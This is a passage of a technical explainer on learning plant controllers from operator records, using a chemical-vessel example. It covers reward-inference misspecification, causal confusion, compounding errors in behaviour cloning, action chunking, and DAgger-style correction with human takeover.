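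If several operators pursue the same reward and each makes the best move most often, that move is also the most common one in their pooled records. But a mixture of careful and careless operators generally does not match any single $\beta$, so the full ranking of moves inferred from the pooled records may be wrong.

These tolerances also depend on knowing the action probabilities exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a tiny error in the probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, an operator who vents 50.5% of the time slightly prefers venting, and the preference reverses at 49.5%, but a thousand recorded occasions give an estimate accurate only to within about three points. The error hardly matters if the choice is close because little is at stake, but a tired operator facing a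 serious hazard can produce the same even split. The probabilities depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by $Q^*$, so nobody can tell from the log whether the stakes or the operator's consistency was low.

### A wrong discount factor or plant model

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose venting now loses 5 points, while not venting creates a 10% chance of a trip an hour later, which carries a penalty of 150 points. An operator whose discount factor is 0.98 per minute discounts the expected loss of 15 points to about 4.5 and does not vent. An engineer who assumes a factor of 0.99 concludes from this choice that the penalty for a trip is below about 91 points.

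If the engineer also uses a discount factor of 0.99 to compute the controller, the two errors cancel and the controller leaves the vent shut, as the operator did. With the true penalty, a factor of 0.99 would have made venting the better choice. Choosing 0.99 to make the controller more far-sighted than the operator would therefore have no benefit.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor and plant model do not guarantee a similar ranking of controllers. In 2023 they had written that the ranking would presumably be similar. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking, and most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. If the discount factor or plant model is even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee a difference below 0.5.

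The proof relies on extreme rewards. Suppose the real chance of a trip is 10% and the engineers' model puts it at 11%. A reward of +1,790 points for a trip and −210 for avoiding one averages +10 in the model and −10 on the vessel. Any engineer would reject such a reward because it favours trips. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the permitted rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still permitted. Their theorem shows that a nearly correct model is not enough on its own, but it does not show that large errors are typical. Engineers can test how much their own results depend on the discount factor and trip probability by repeating the inference with several plausible values of each.

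### Preferences and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

Engineers who do not know what mistakes an operator makes might hope to infer the mistakes and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. An operator who always keeps the pressure low might:

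- dislike high pressure and plan well;
- want high pressure and always choose the worst way to get it;
- want nothing and follow a fixed routine;
- want only to perform the recorded actions, and never look beyond the next step.

All four descriptions predict the same actions. Recording the operator in more situations may not help distinguish them, because a suitable planner can explain the new behaviour too.

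Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair has to generate the operator's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed-routine explanation adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish the operator's reward from its exact opposite.

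Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person's biases would be more complex than these artificial ones. This claim is weaker because a realistic account could be very long and still be the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Even then, the reversed reward would be almost as simple.

In practice, engineers reasonably assume that the vessel's operator is not trying to cause a trip and failing, but this assumption comes from outside the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

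Shah and colleagues used simulated people with various biases to test whether learning how a person plans helps to infer their rewards. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the rewards of some tasks are known. When some rewards were known, they trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning on those tasks, then used it to find the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on the others. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results much more than learning the bias helped. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning from data and using what psychologists know about human biases. A plant could supply tasks with known rewards by running simulator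 exercises with an announced scoring rule, although operators may behave differently in an exercise.

A known bias can help a method infer an expert's rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so their actions reveal nothing about those rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one is larger. This helps only if the method accounts for the person's over-optimism.

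### Learning from several imperfect operators

In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published a method that needs neither an optimal expert nor a probability model of how people make mistakes. Engineers instead declare a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each operator $k$ falls short of the best possible controller. The method keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

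$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every operator } k,$$

where $J_r$ is the score under $r$. Each added operator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

In a simplified version of the vessel, venting loses 5 points, and continuing carries a 10% chance of a trip with an unknown penalty. One operator always vents, and the engineers declare that this is within 2 points of the best choice. Continuing must then lose at least 3 points on average, so the penalty is at least 30. Another operator always continues, and the engineers declare a limit of 4 points. Continuing can then lose at most 9 points on average, so the penalty is at most 90. The method assumes that operators stay within their declared limits. If the true penalty is 150, the second operator falls 10 points short of the best choice, and the 4-point limit rules out the true penalty.

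Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the operators behaves almost optimally and the declared limits are small. They also prove that these rewards can be nearly right when every operator is poor, if the operators' strengths cover enough different situations and the limits are small. A generous limit avoids excluding the true reward but rules out fewer wrong ones.

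In one test on a 20-by-20 grid, each simulated demonstrator knew one of 20 shortcuts. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. With their method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often. In a second test, a language model learned from one to five demonstrators, who each knew one arithmetic tool. Averaged across the different numbers of demonstrators, the model trained with the new method ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL. With all five demonstrators, the new method reached 75%.

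These results are encouraging for a plant where one operator is good at start-ups and another at cooling faults. However, the method still allows many rewards, including one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a clearly worse controller. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them in that case. For a plant, an independent estimate of each operator's shortfall would be safer, because tuning against the same log cannot reveal a mistake that all the operators share.

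### Reasons that are missing from the log

Some behaviour that looks random is a sensible response to information missing from the log. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists allow for this by assuming that the decision maker sees more of the state than the researcher does. A perfectly consistent person can then appear to choose at random. Under standard assumptions about the hidden part of the state, this leads to the same kind of formula as the noisy models in IRL, so researchers cannot tell from the formula whether an operator was careless or well informed.

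The difference matters once a controller takes over. Suppose that on one occasion in ten, a colleague phones the operator to say that a cooling pump is about to shut down. The operator opens the vent only after such a call, at a penalty of 5 points. If the pump shuts down while the vent is closed, the vessel trips, at a penalty of 100 points. The log records the same pressure on every occasion but not the calls.

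| Rule | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Operator, who hears the calls | 0.5 |
| Always vent | 5 |
| Vent at random, as often as the operator does | 9.5 |
| Never vent, the operator's most common choice | 10 |

A controller without the phone should always vent. The operator vented only a tenth of the time, so copying the operator is almost the worst thing the controller can do. A larger log would only give a more precise estimate of how often the operator vented.

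A feature missing from the reward model causes a related error. If operators avoid venting at night because the noise disturbs neighbours, and the model has no feature for noise, IRL will attribute their reluctance to something else, such as the value of the gas. Engineers can also be wrong about which actions were available, for example if the vent stayed shut because a maintenance crew had locked it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about the available choices can be catastrophic for reward inference.

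### Copying a trace of the expert's last action

Adding columns to the log can also make a cloned controller worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A controller trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. This matches the records well, but when the controller drives, the light stays off until the controller brakes, so it may never start braking. De Haan and colleagues call it *causal confusion* when a controller relies on an effect of the expert's action instead of its cause.

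"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments in which cloned controllers received the expert's previous action as an extra input, added to the state in simple control tasks and displayed on the screen in Atari games. These controllers performed worse than those without the extra input. The previous action predicts the next one very well in the records, but it does not explain why the expert changes course.

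As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with different subsets of the inputs. To find the right subset, they either ran the controllers and compared their scores, or asked the expert what to do in states where the controllers disagreed. Both methods need data that the original log doesn't contain.

Later work took two main directions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) trained the network to discard information about the previous action while keeping what it needed to predict the next one. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied experts who know something that the learner can only work out over time. It found that a cloned controller may treat its own past actions as if the expert had taken them, and so keep repeating them.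 On the vessel, the controller would treat a closed vent as evidence that nobody had phoned about the pump, even though it had left the vent closed itself. The paper shows that methods that train on the controller's own runs are better at recovering from this.

Plant logs are especially prone to this problem because operators leave most valves alone most of the time. If an operator moves the vent valve ten times in an eight-hour shift, a controller that always repeats the previous position matches 470 of the 480 one-minute rows, or 98%, even though it never responds to plant conditions.

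### Auditing the records

Before fitting a model, engineers should label each row of data with the operator, the crew and the number of hours since the shift began. Comparing what different operators did in similar states shows where they disagree, and comparing the first and last hours of a shift may reveal the effects of fatigue. Experienced operators should then review the most common action in each important situation, because these comparisons won't reveal a bad habit that all the operators share.

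The next step is to count the separate events in the log rather than its rows, because a 40-minute pressure upset fills 40 rows but is only one event. For each operating mode, the count should include start-ups, shutdowns, equipment faults, near misses and trips, and record whether a person or an automatic system ended each event. Permits and maintenance records show when a valve was locked and the operator had no choice.

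To estimate how much information is missing, engineers can draw a random sample of valve moves and ask the operators why they made them, with radio recordings and handover notes to help them remember. If 15 of 100 moves had a reason that the log omits, the true share of such moves is probably between about 9% and 23%. Moves that should have happened but did not are harder to find, so the sample should also include periods when the pressure rose and nobody acted.

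Engineers should also check the timing of every input. If the historian stores a valve command in the same row as the gas flow that it caused, the controller can learn to predict the command from its effect. Engineers can test for this by training the controller with and without past commands, alarm acknowledgements and similar traces, then scoring both versions only on the rows where the operator changed something. A controller that only repeats the last position scores zero on those rows.

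Where operators relied on a phone call or a sound, the plant can add that information as a controller input, for example by connecting the pump schedule, and start a new log that includes it. Until then, a person should keep making the decisions that depend on it.

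## How small errors grow once the controller acts for itself

A cloned controller can match the operator on 99.9% of the rows in the log and still lose control of the vessel, because its own actions affect which states come next. In the invented example below, the pressure holds steady if the vent opening matches what the operator would choose. The pressure rises by 0.05 bar over the next minute for each percentage point the opening falls short.

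| Minute | Pressure (bar) | Rows in the log near this pressure | Operator's opening | Controller's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.10 | 20,000 | 24% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.15 | 900 | 26% | 23% |
| 2 | 10.30 | 6 | 32% | 24% |
| 3 | 10.70 | 0 | 48% | 28% |
| 4 | 11.70 | 0 | 88% | 28% |

The controller's first error, of one percentage point, raises the vessel's pressure slightly, to a level where the log has fewer examples and the controller is less accurate. The controller then makes a larger error, which raises the pressure further, and after four minutes the relief valve is close to opening. The log has almost no examples at these pressures, so the later errors barely affect the controller's score on the log.

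Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) describes the same failure in a driving game. A simple linear function predicted the player's steering well, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. Yet the car failed three or four times a lap. No amount of extra driving data fixed this because, as in Pomerleau's road-following experiments, extra driving mostly adds more pictures of the middle of the road.

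### A bound that grows with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can hurt performance. Let $T$ now denote the number of steps in a run instead of the dynamics, and suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the chance that, in the states the operator reaches at step $t$, the controller's action differs from the operator's, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over the run.

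Until its first mistake, the controller visits exactly the states that the operator would have visited. The chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that nothing is certain, and each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps could carry the full penalty of 1. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra penalty} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

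With an error rate of 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps, or about 17 hours of vessel operation, the bound is $0.001 \times 1{,}000^2 = 1{,}000$ mistakes, or one at every step. If errors did not compound, the controller would make about $\varepsilon T = 1$ mistake.

The worst case can occur when a controller always gets the first step wrong but matches the operator on the other 999. Its average error is also 0.1%, but if nothing can undo the first mistake, the whole run is lost. If the errors are instead spread evenly and the controller never recovers from one, it loses about 368 of the 1,000 steps on average.

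Mistakes do less harm when the operator could quickly correct them. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately. The extra penalty is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, or 5 points in the example if $u = 5$. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the controller itself reaches, which the log does not contain. Engineers can measure it only by running the controller and asking the operator what to do in those states, as the training method DAgger does.

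Bagnell adds that $T$ should be read as how long one mistake can affect the process. If the effect of a wrong valve move dies out within 20 minutes, the relevant $T$ is closer to 20 than to 1,000.

### Training that removes the dependence on length

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid this growth if it uses the *log-loss*, which penalises the controller for giving a low probability to the recorded action:

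$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of candidate controllers. For an operator who always takes the same action in the same state, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The log contains $n$ runs, and $R$ is the maximum total reward for a run. The bound does not include the length of the run. Suppose a run earns 1 point if it ends without a trip and 0 otherwise. With a million candidate controllers, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the learned controller's chance of finishing without a trip is at most 14 percentage points below the operator's, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

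The proof compares whole runs. A run passes through the same states under the controller as under the operator until their actions first differ, so the chance that their actions differ at least once during a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Log-loss training limits that chance directly, and a run in which their actions differ can lose at most $R$.

The result holds only if one of the candidates is the operator's exact rule, the controller uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward does not grow with the length of the run. Fitting a separate rule for each step brings back the dependence on length. If every minute can earn a point, $R = T$ and the possible loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the operator acts partly at random, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and when $R = T$ the number of runs needed can grow with $T^2$.

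The first condition is the hardest to meet in a plant. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that perfect imitation is often impossible because the learner and the expert have different information, as when a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. Similarly, if a plant operator acts on phone calls that the log doesn't record, a controller that uses only the logged data can't reproduce the operator's behavior.

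Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game. On the robot, the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow as runs got longer, and in the game it shrank slightly. The experts were themselves trained controllers, which are easier to copy exactly than people are.

### Why valves and steering are harder

Foster and colleagues' proof treats any difference between the controller's choice and the operator's as a disagreement. This works for choices such as "open" or "shut", but a valve can take any position, and a controller that gives 20.01% where the operator chose 20% has disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple learning problem in which $n$ examples reduce the average error to about $1/n$, but the learner never matches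 the expert exactly. The chance of a disagreement during the run is 100%, so the bound is useless. Whether such small errors matter depends on how the process responds to them.

Small errors can grow exponentially even in a process that damps disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and with the expert in charge. They prove that in some of these systems, errors can still grow this way under every *simple* controller learned from records alone. A simple controller looks only at the current state, responds smoothly to it, and adds at most the same kind of random noise everywhere. Over $T$ steps, its error in operation can be $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is. For 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000.

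The proof uses two systems, A and B, each with its own expert. In part of the records a coordinate $x$ stays at zero, and there the two systems look identical, so the learner cannot tell which one it is controlling. A small error made elsewhere then moves $x$ away from zero. From that point the controller adds some multiple of $x$ to its action, and the combined effect multiplies $x$ by a fixed factor at every step. With one choice of the constants in the construction, the factors are:

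| Controller's response to $x$ | Factor in system A | Factor in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's: −1.5 | 0 | −2.375 |
| Expert B's: +0.875 | 2.375 | 0 |
| None: 0 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| Best compromise: −0.3125 | 1.19 | −1.19 |

A deviation grows whenever the factor that multiplies it at each step has an absolute value greater than 1. Each expert removes a deviation at once in its own system but more than doubles it in the other. Even the best compromise between the two experts lets a deviation grow about a thousandfold in 40 steps.

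Both systems are stable without control, so the row for no response may look odd. System A is stable only because $x$ interacts with a second coordinate. The expert's recorded actions cancel that interaction, and so does a controller that copies them. Sending no commands would keep either system stable but would not imitate the expert.

A more complex controller can avoid this problem by alternating between the two experts' responses, which brings $x$ to zero within two steps in either system, although $x$ may more than double first. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe controllers that avoid it by using random choices or abrupt changes in the response. They suggest that this may partly explain why more complex controllers work well in robotics, but call their evidence preliminary.

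Their simulation of such a system shows that a score on the records can be misleading. With more training, ordinary cloning's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error in operation rose. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and executing four or eight predicted actions at a time improved it further. Random commands did better than every learned controller. The errors they caused were larger at first, but the system damped those errors, while the learned controllers' errors kept feeding back into their own actions.

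Many learned robot controllers only choose a target position, and a lower-level PD controller, which responds to the present error and its rate of change, moves the arm there. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the PD controller's settings affect how strongly cloning errors grow. The bound on failure is tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones, so validation error alone can rank the settings wrongly. Retuning a plant's lower-level controllers could therefore make the learned controller above them less safe without changing its score on the recorded data.

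### Unstable systems, and IRL from records alone

Simchowitz and colleagues' result is harsher for systems that may be unstable without control. A heat-producing reaction can be unstable because a higher temperature speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat. For some such systems, the error in operation over a run of $T$ steps grows like $2^T$, or about a thousandfold in ten steps, until it reaches the maximum possible penalty. No method that learns only from expert records can avoid this, even if its controller changes its actions abruptly, acts randomly or uses the whole history of the run. The number of state variables the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

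These theorems concern the worst system in a family. They mean that expert records alone cannot guarantee that a plant will avoid this behavior. They do not predict that every unstable plant will behave this way, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions.

IRL has the same problem if it works only from records. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorems apply however the learner uses the data, so they cover a controller that optimises an inferred reward as well as one that copies actions. They also cover methods that are given the true reward, because optimising it still requires the dynamics.

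Knowing the dynamics, as classical IRL requires, removes the problem, because engineers can then reject every controller that would make the system unstable. Fitting a model to the same log does not remove it if the log is consistent with both system A and system B. The theorems also do not cover methods that run the controller on the plant or in an accurate simulator, because running it reveals how the system responds.

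Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning can also avoid exponential growth in error when the expert's recorded states are sufficiently spread, meaning they vary smoothly in every direction instead of following a thin line. A small average error then implies a small error in neighbouring states. The proof also requires that the expert can stabilise the system, that the learned controller is smooth, and that its error on the records is already low. Under these conditions, the extra penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the run, even if the system is unstable without control.

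Small random changes to the expert's actions can produce this spread. On the vessel, engineers could add small random valve movements while the operator keeps control. These movements must stay small enough to be safe, so the data would cover the states around 10 bar thoroughly but would not reach 11.8 bar.

### Rounding the actions

Engineers could also make the continuous problem discrete by rounding valve positions to the nearest 5% and training with log-loss. Cao and Xie (2026) study this approach, called *quantisation*, in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. More data reduces the learning error but not the rounding error, which can also compound.

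The effect of rounding provably grows only polynomially with the length of the run, for example with its square, if the dynamics are stable and the rounded controller is smooth, meaning that similar states give similar probabilities for each action once very small differences in the action are ignored. An operator who chooses 20% a little more often than 15% as the pressure rises may satisfy this condition. One who always switches from 15% to 20% at exactly 10.1 bar does not, because a tiny difference in pressure around that point changes the action completely.

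The rounding method matters too. Equal bins limit the error for every possible action, but a quantiser that learns its own representative actions may have a small average error on the expert's records and still violate the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses in operation. Cao and Xie also propose adding a learned model of the dynamics, which removes the need for a smooth controller.

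### Why executing several actions at once helps

Most modern robot controllers use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. This usually improves a cloned controller, which is surprising because errors should be harder to correct when the controller acts between observations. The usual explanation is that errors have fewer chances to compound when the controller makes fewer decisions. Two papers from August 2026 tested this explanation and reached different conclusions.

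Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with *delayed* controllers, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. A delayed controller makes just as many decisions as an ordinary one. They also tried choosing the delay at random at each step. These are some of the success rates on simulated robot tasks:

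| Tasks | Ordinary | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, average of 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic, Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed controller did better than the chunked one, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main benefit of chunking there. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking reduces compounding errors mostly because it relies on older observations. An earlier state looks more like the expert's records because errors have had less time to build up. Lazzati's group also proves that, for smooth and deterministic dynamics, a delay gives the same improved bound as chunking.

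The delay also helped to reproduce human habits. Human actions on Libero-90 were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. When opening a drawer, people paused at the handle before pulling, and a controller given only the current image has no record of how long it has paused. Yet chunking did not help most on the tasks with the most history-dependent behaviour, so Lazzati and colleagues looked for a further cause. A chunked controller learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, so it works much like a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random uses all of these predictions, and on the Robomimic tasks it recovered most of chunking's advantage over a single delay.

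Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on human habits. Their controllers always predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. They then replaced the person with a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the controller could observe. With this expert, taking a new observation after every action worked best on all four simulated tasks, one of which was screwing a leg into a table. Adding pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the script made longer sequences useful again.

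On the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors directly. With only 100 demonstrations, carrying out four actions at a time worked best even for the scripted expert without hidden habits, which suggests that compounding mattered. Increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations only slightly changed the best number of actions to carry out at a time. Three rounds of expert corrections, each adding 40 demonstrations, did not noticeably change that number for the history-dependent expert and changed it only slightly for the expert without hidden habits.

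Giving the controller a longer history had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent script, controllers that saw 12 to 20 past frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs. The best controller with two frames carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, extending the history from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions to carry out at a time from eight to two and raised the success rate.

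The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for each Libero task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more and found signs of errors compounding strongly only with 100. Both groups agree that human demonstrators rely on history that a typical controller cannot see.

Plant operators do this too, for instance when they move a valve and wait ten minutes to see the effect. Chunking could help a controller reproduce that wait, but if it carried out ten one-minute actions without reading new measurements, it might not respond to a sudden pressure rise for up to ten minutes. A delayed controller would react just as late. Giving the controller a longer history keeps it responsive, but engineers then have to check that it has not simply learned to repeat its last action.

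### Drift from within and change from outside

In the cases so far, the controller itself causes the distribution shift. The plant is the same one that produced the log, and the operator would know what to do in the unfamiliar states, so engineers can reduce this kind of shift by recording the operator's actions in those states.

Other changes come from outside the controller, such as deposits building up on the cooling coil, a new feedstock that reacts faster, or a summer hotter than any in the log. These would happen whoever was in charge, and they can make a perfect copy of the operator wrong. Suppose the operator opened the vent to 32% at 10.3 bar when the coil was clean, but the vent needs to be opened to 45% now that the coil is fouled. A controller trained on unlimited records from the clean coil would still open it to 32%, because those records describe the plant before it changed.

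Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems show how serious this can be. Both are stable without control, but if wear turned system A into system B, a controller that copied expert A perfectly would multiply the size of any small deviation by 2.375 at every step.

An outside change can also start the drift. If a new feedstock raises the usual pressure to 10.3 bar, the controller in the opening example has only six relevant rows of data from the moment it starts, and its errors grow from there. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by giving control back to the operator. If the readings return to familiar values, the controller probably caused the drift. If they stay unfamiliar, something in the plant or its surroundings has probably changed.

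A controller that stops when its inputs are unlike those in the log might detect the new feedstock but miss the fouled coil. With the coil fouled, a pressure of 10.3 bar looks the same as before, and only the vessel's response to the vent is different. To detect that change, engineers have to compare the pressure's current response to each valve movement with its response in the log.

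## Training on the controller's own mistakes

One way to cover the states that a slightly wrong controller drifts into is to let it drift under supervision and ask the operator what to do there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first controller on the expert's records.
2. Run it and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
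4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new controller on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a number of rounds, then keep the controller that does best in validation.

In the earlier example, where the pressure drifted up to 11.7 bar, the operator would give the correct vent opening for every pressure in the run, including 32% at 10.3 bar and 88% at 11.7 bar. The retrained controller would open the vent further at 10.3 bar, so the pressure would stay closer to normal in its next run. The controller would then make other mistakes for the operator to correct.

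A few new rows of corrections among half a million barely change the average error, so engineers may have to give them extra weight. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), a study of robot hands, the latest corrections make up a fixed share of each training batch.

### Why the error stops compounding

Plain cloning has a worst-case penalty that grows with the square of the run length $T$. DAgger trains on the states that the controller itself reaches, and Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the controllers satisfies

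$$\text{extra penalty} \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single candidate controller achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$.

In the proof, each round tests the current controller on the states it reaches, and retraining then picks the controller that would have done best across all the tests so far. For suitable loss functions, the controllers picked this way do almost as well on average as the best fixed controller chosen with hindsight. At least one of them must therefore have a low error on the states it reaches, as the linear bound requires.

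The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, which means thousands of rounds for a run of 1,000 steps with $u = 5$. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum, but the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex. In practice, engineers run a few rounds and judge the result by testing it.

If the operator's labels depend on information from phone calls that the controller never receives, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds follow. The bound becomes quadratic in $T$ again if the expert cannot recover from the controller's mistakes. For example, above some temperature, the reaction in the vessel might run away whatever anyone does with the valves. One mistake that takes it there can ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ grows in proportion to $T$. The operator can still label those states, but the useful labels are for earlier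 states, when there is still time to act.

Correction data can omit such states. When Zeng and colleagues collected corrections for their robots, they discarded a failed run after ten consecutive unsuccessful rescue attempts. A plant should record similar cases because they show where recovery may be impossible.

### The risk of letting an unready controller act

Step 2 puts a controller in charge before anyone has reason to trust it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that real attempts take time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can cause damage or leave a robot unable to continue its original plan.

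DAgger lets the expert share control. In round $i$, the system uses the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise. A high $\beta_i$ makes the run safer but keeps it close to the states that the log already covers, and at $\beta_i = 1$ the method is the same as behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues often got the best results by giving the learner full control after the first round, but they tested their controllers in video games, where a crash does no damage.

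The expert's labels may also be worse than the expert's normal work. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) explains that a driver who labels states while the learner steers cannot control how the car moves. The driver responds late and then overcorrects. On the vessel, an operator might ask for a vent opening of 40%, see the pressure keep rising because the controller is still using 28%, and ask for 60%. The new data would then contain an opening the operator would never have needed.

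### Taking over only when needed

These problems are smaller if the expert watches the controller and takes over completely when something goes wrong. The expert then feels the system respond, and the recovery goes into the training data. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) works this way and learns only from the periods when the expert is in control.

Expert Intervention Learning, a method by Spencer and colleagues, also learns from the rest of the run, when the driver leaves the car alone. It assumes that whatever the car does then is good enough. A takeover means that the car had reached a bad state, and the driver's actions show how to get out of it. The method constrains the learned long-run value of each action to be above a threshold if the driver tolerated the action and below it if the action led to a takeover. In tests with a simulated and a real car, the method learned to avoid collisions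 from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, not counting the time the driver spent watching.

The method depends on when people intervene. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Expert Intervention Learning marks states as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control, and that such methods work well only if the expert intervenes consistently. This is harder in a plant, because a bad valve move may take ten minutes to affect the pressure, and the method would then mark the wrong rows as bad. An operator busy with another screen also does not intervene, which the method would count as approval.

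For robot hands, *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* reduces the delay by letting the operator return the robot to any point in the last five seconds, so the correction begins before the error has grown. A plant simulator could offer the same function, though a real chemical reaction cannot be rewound.

The controller can also request help itself, so the expert need not watch constantly. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compared two rules for triggering these requests in a small driving simulation, with a trained program as the expert. Under a rule based on the learner's uncertainty, the car requested help almost continuously on a straight road during the first 2,000 steps. Under the study's own rule, it requested help less often as it improved, and by 4,000 steps it no longer needed help. On a vessel,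 either rule could miss a mistake if the controller was confident in its action, so an operator would still have to watch.

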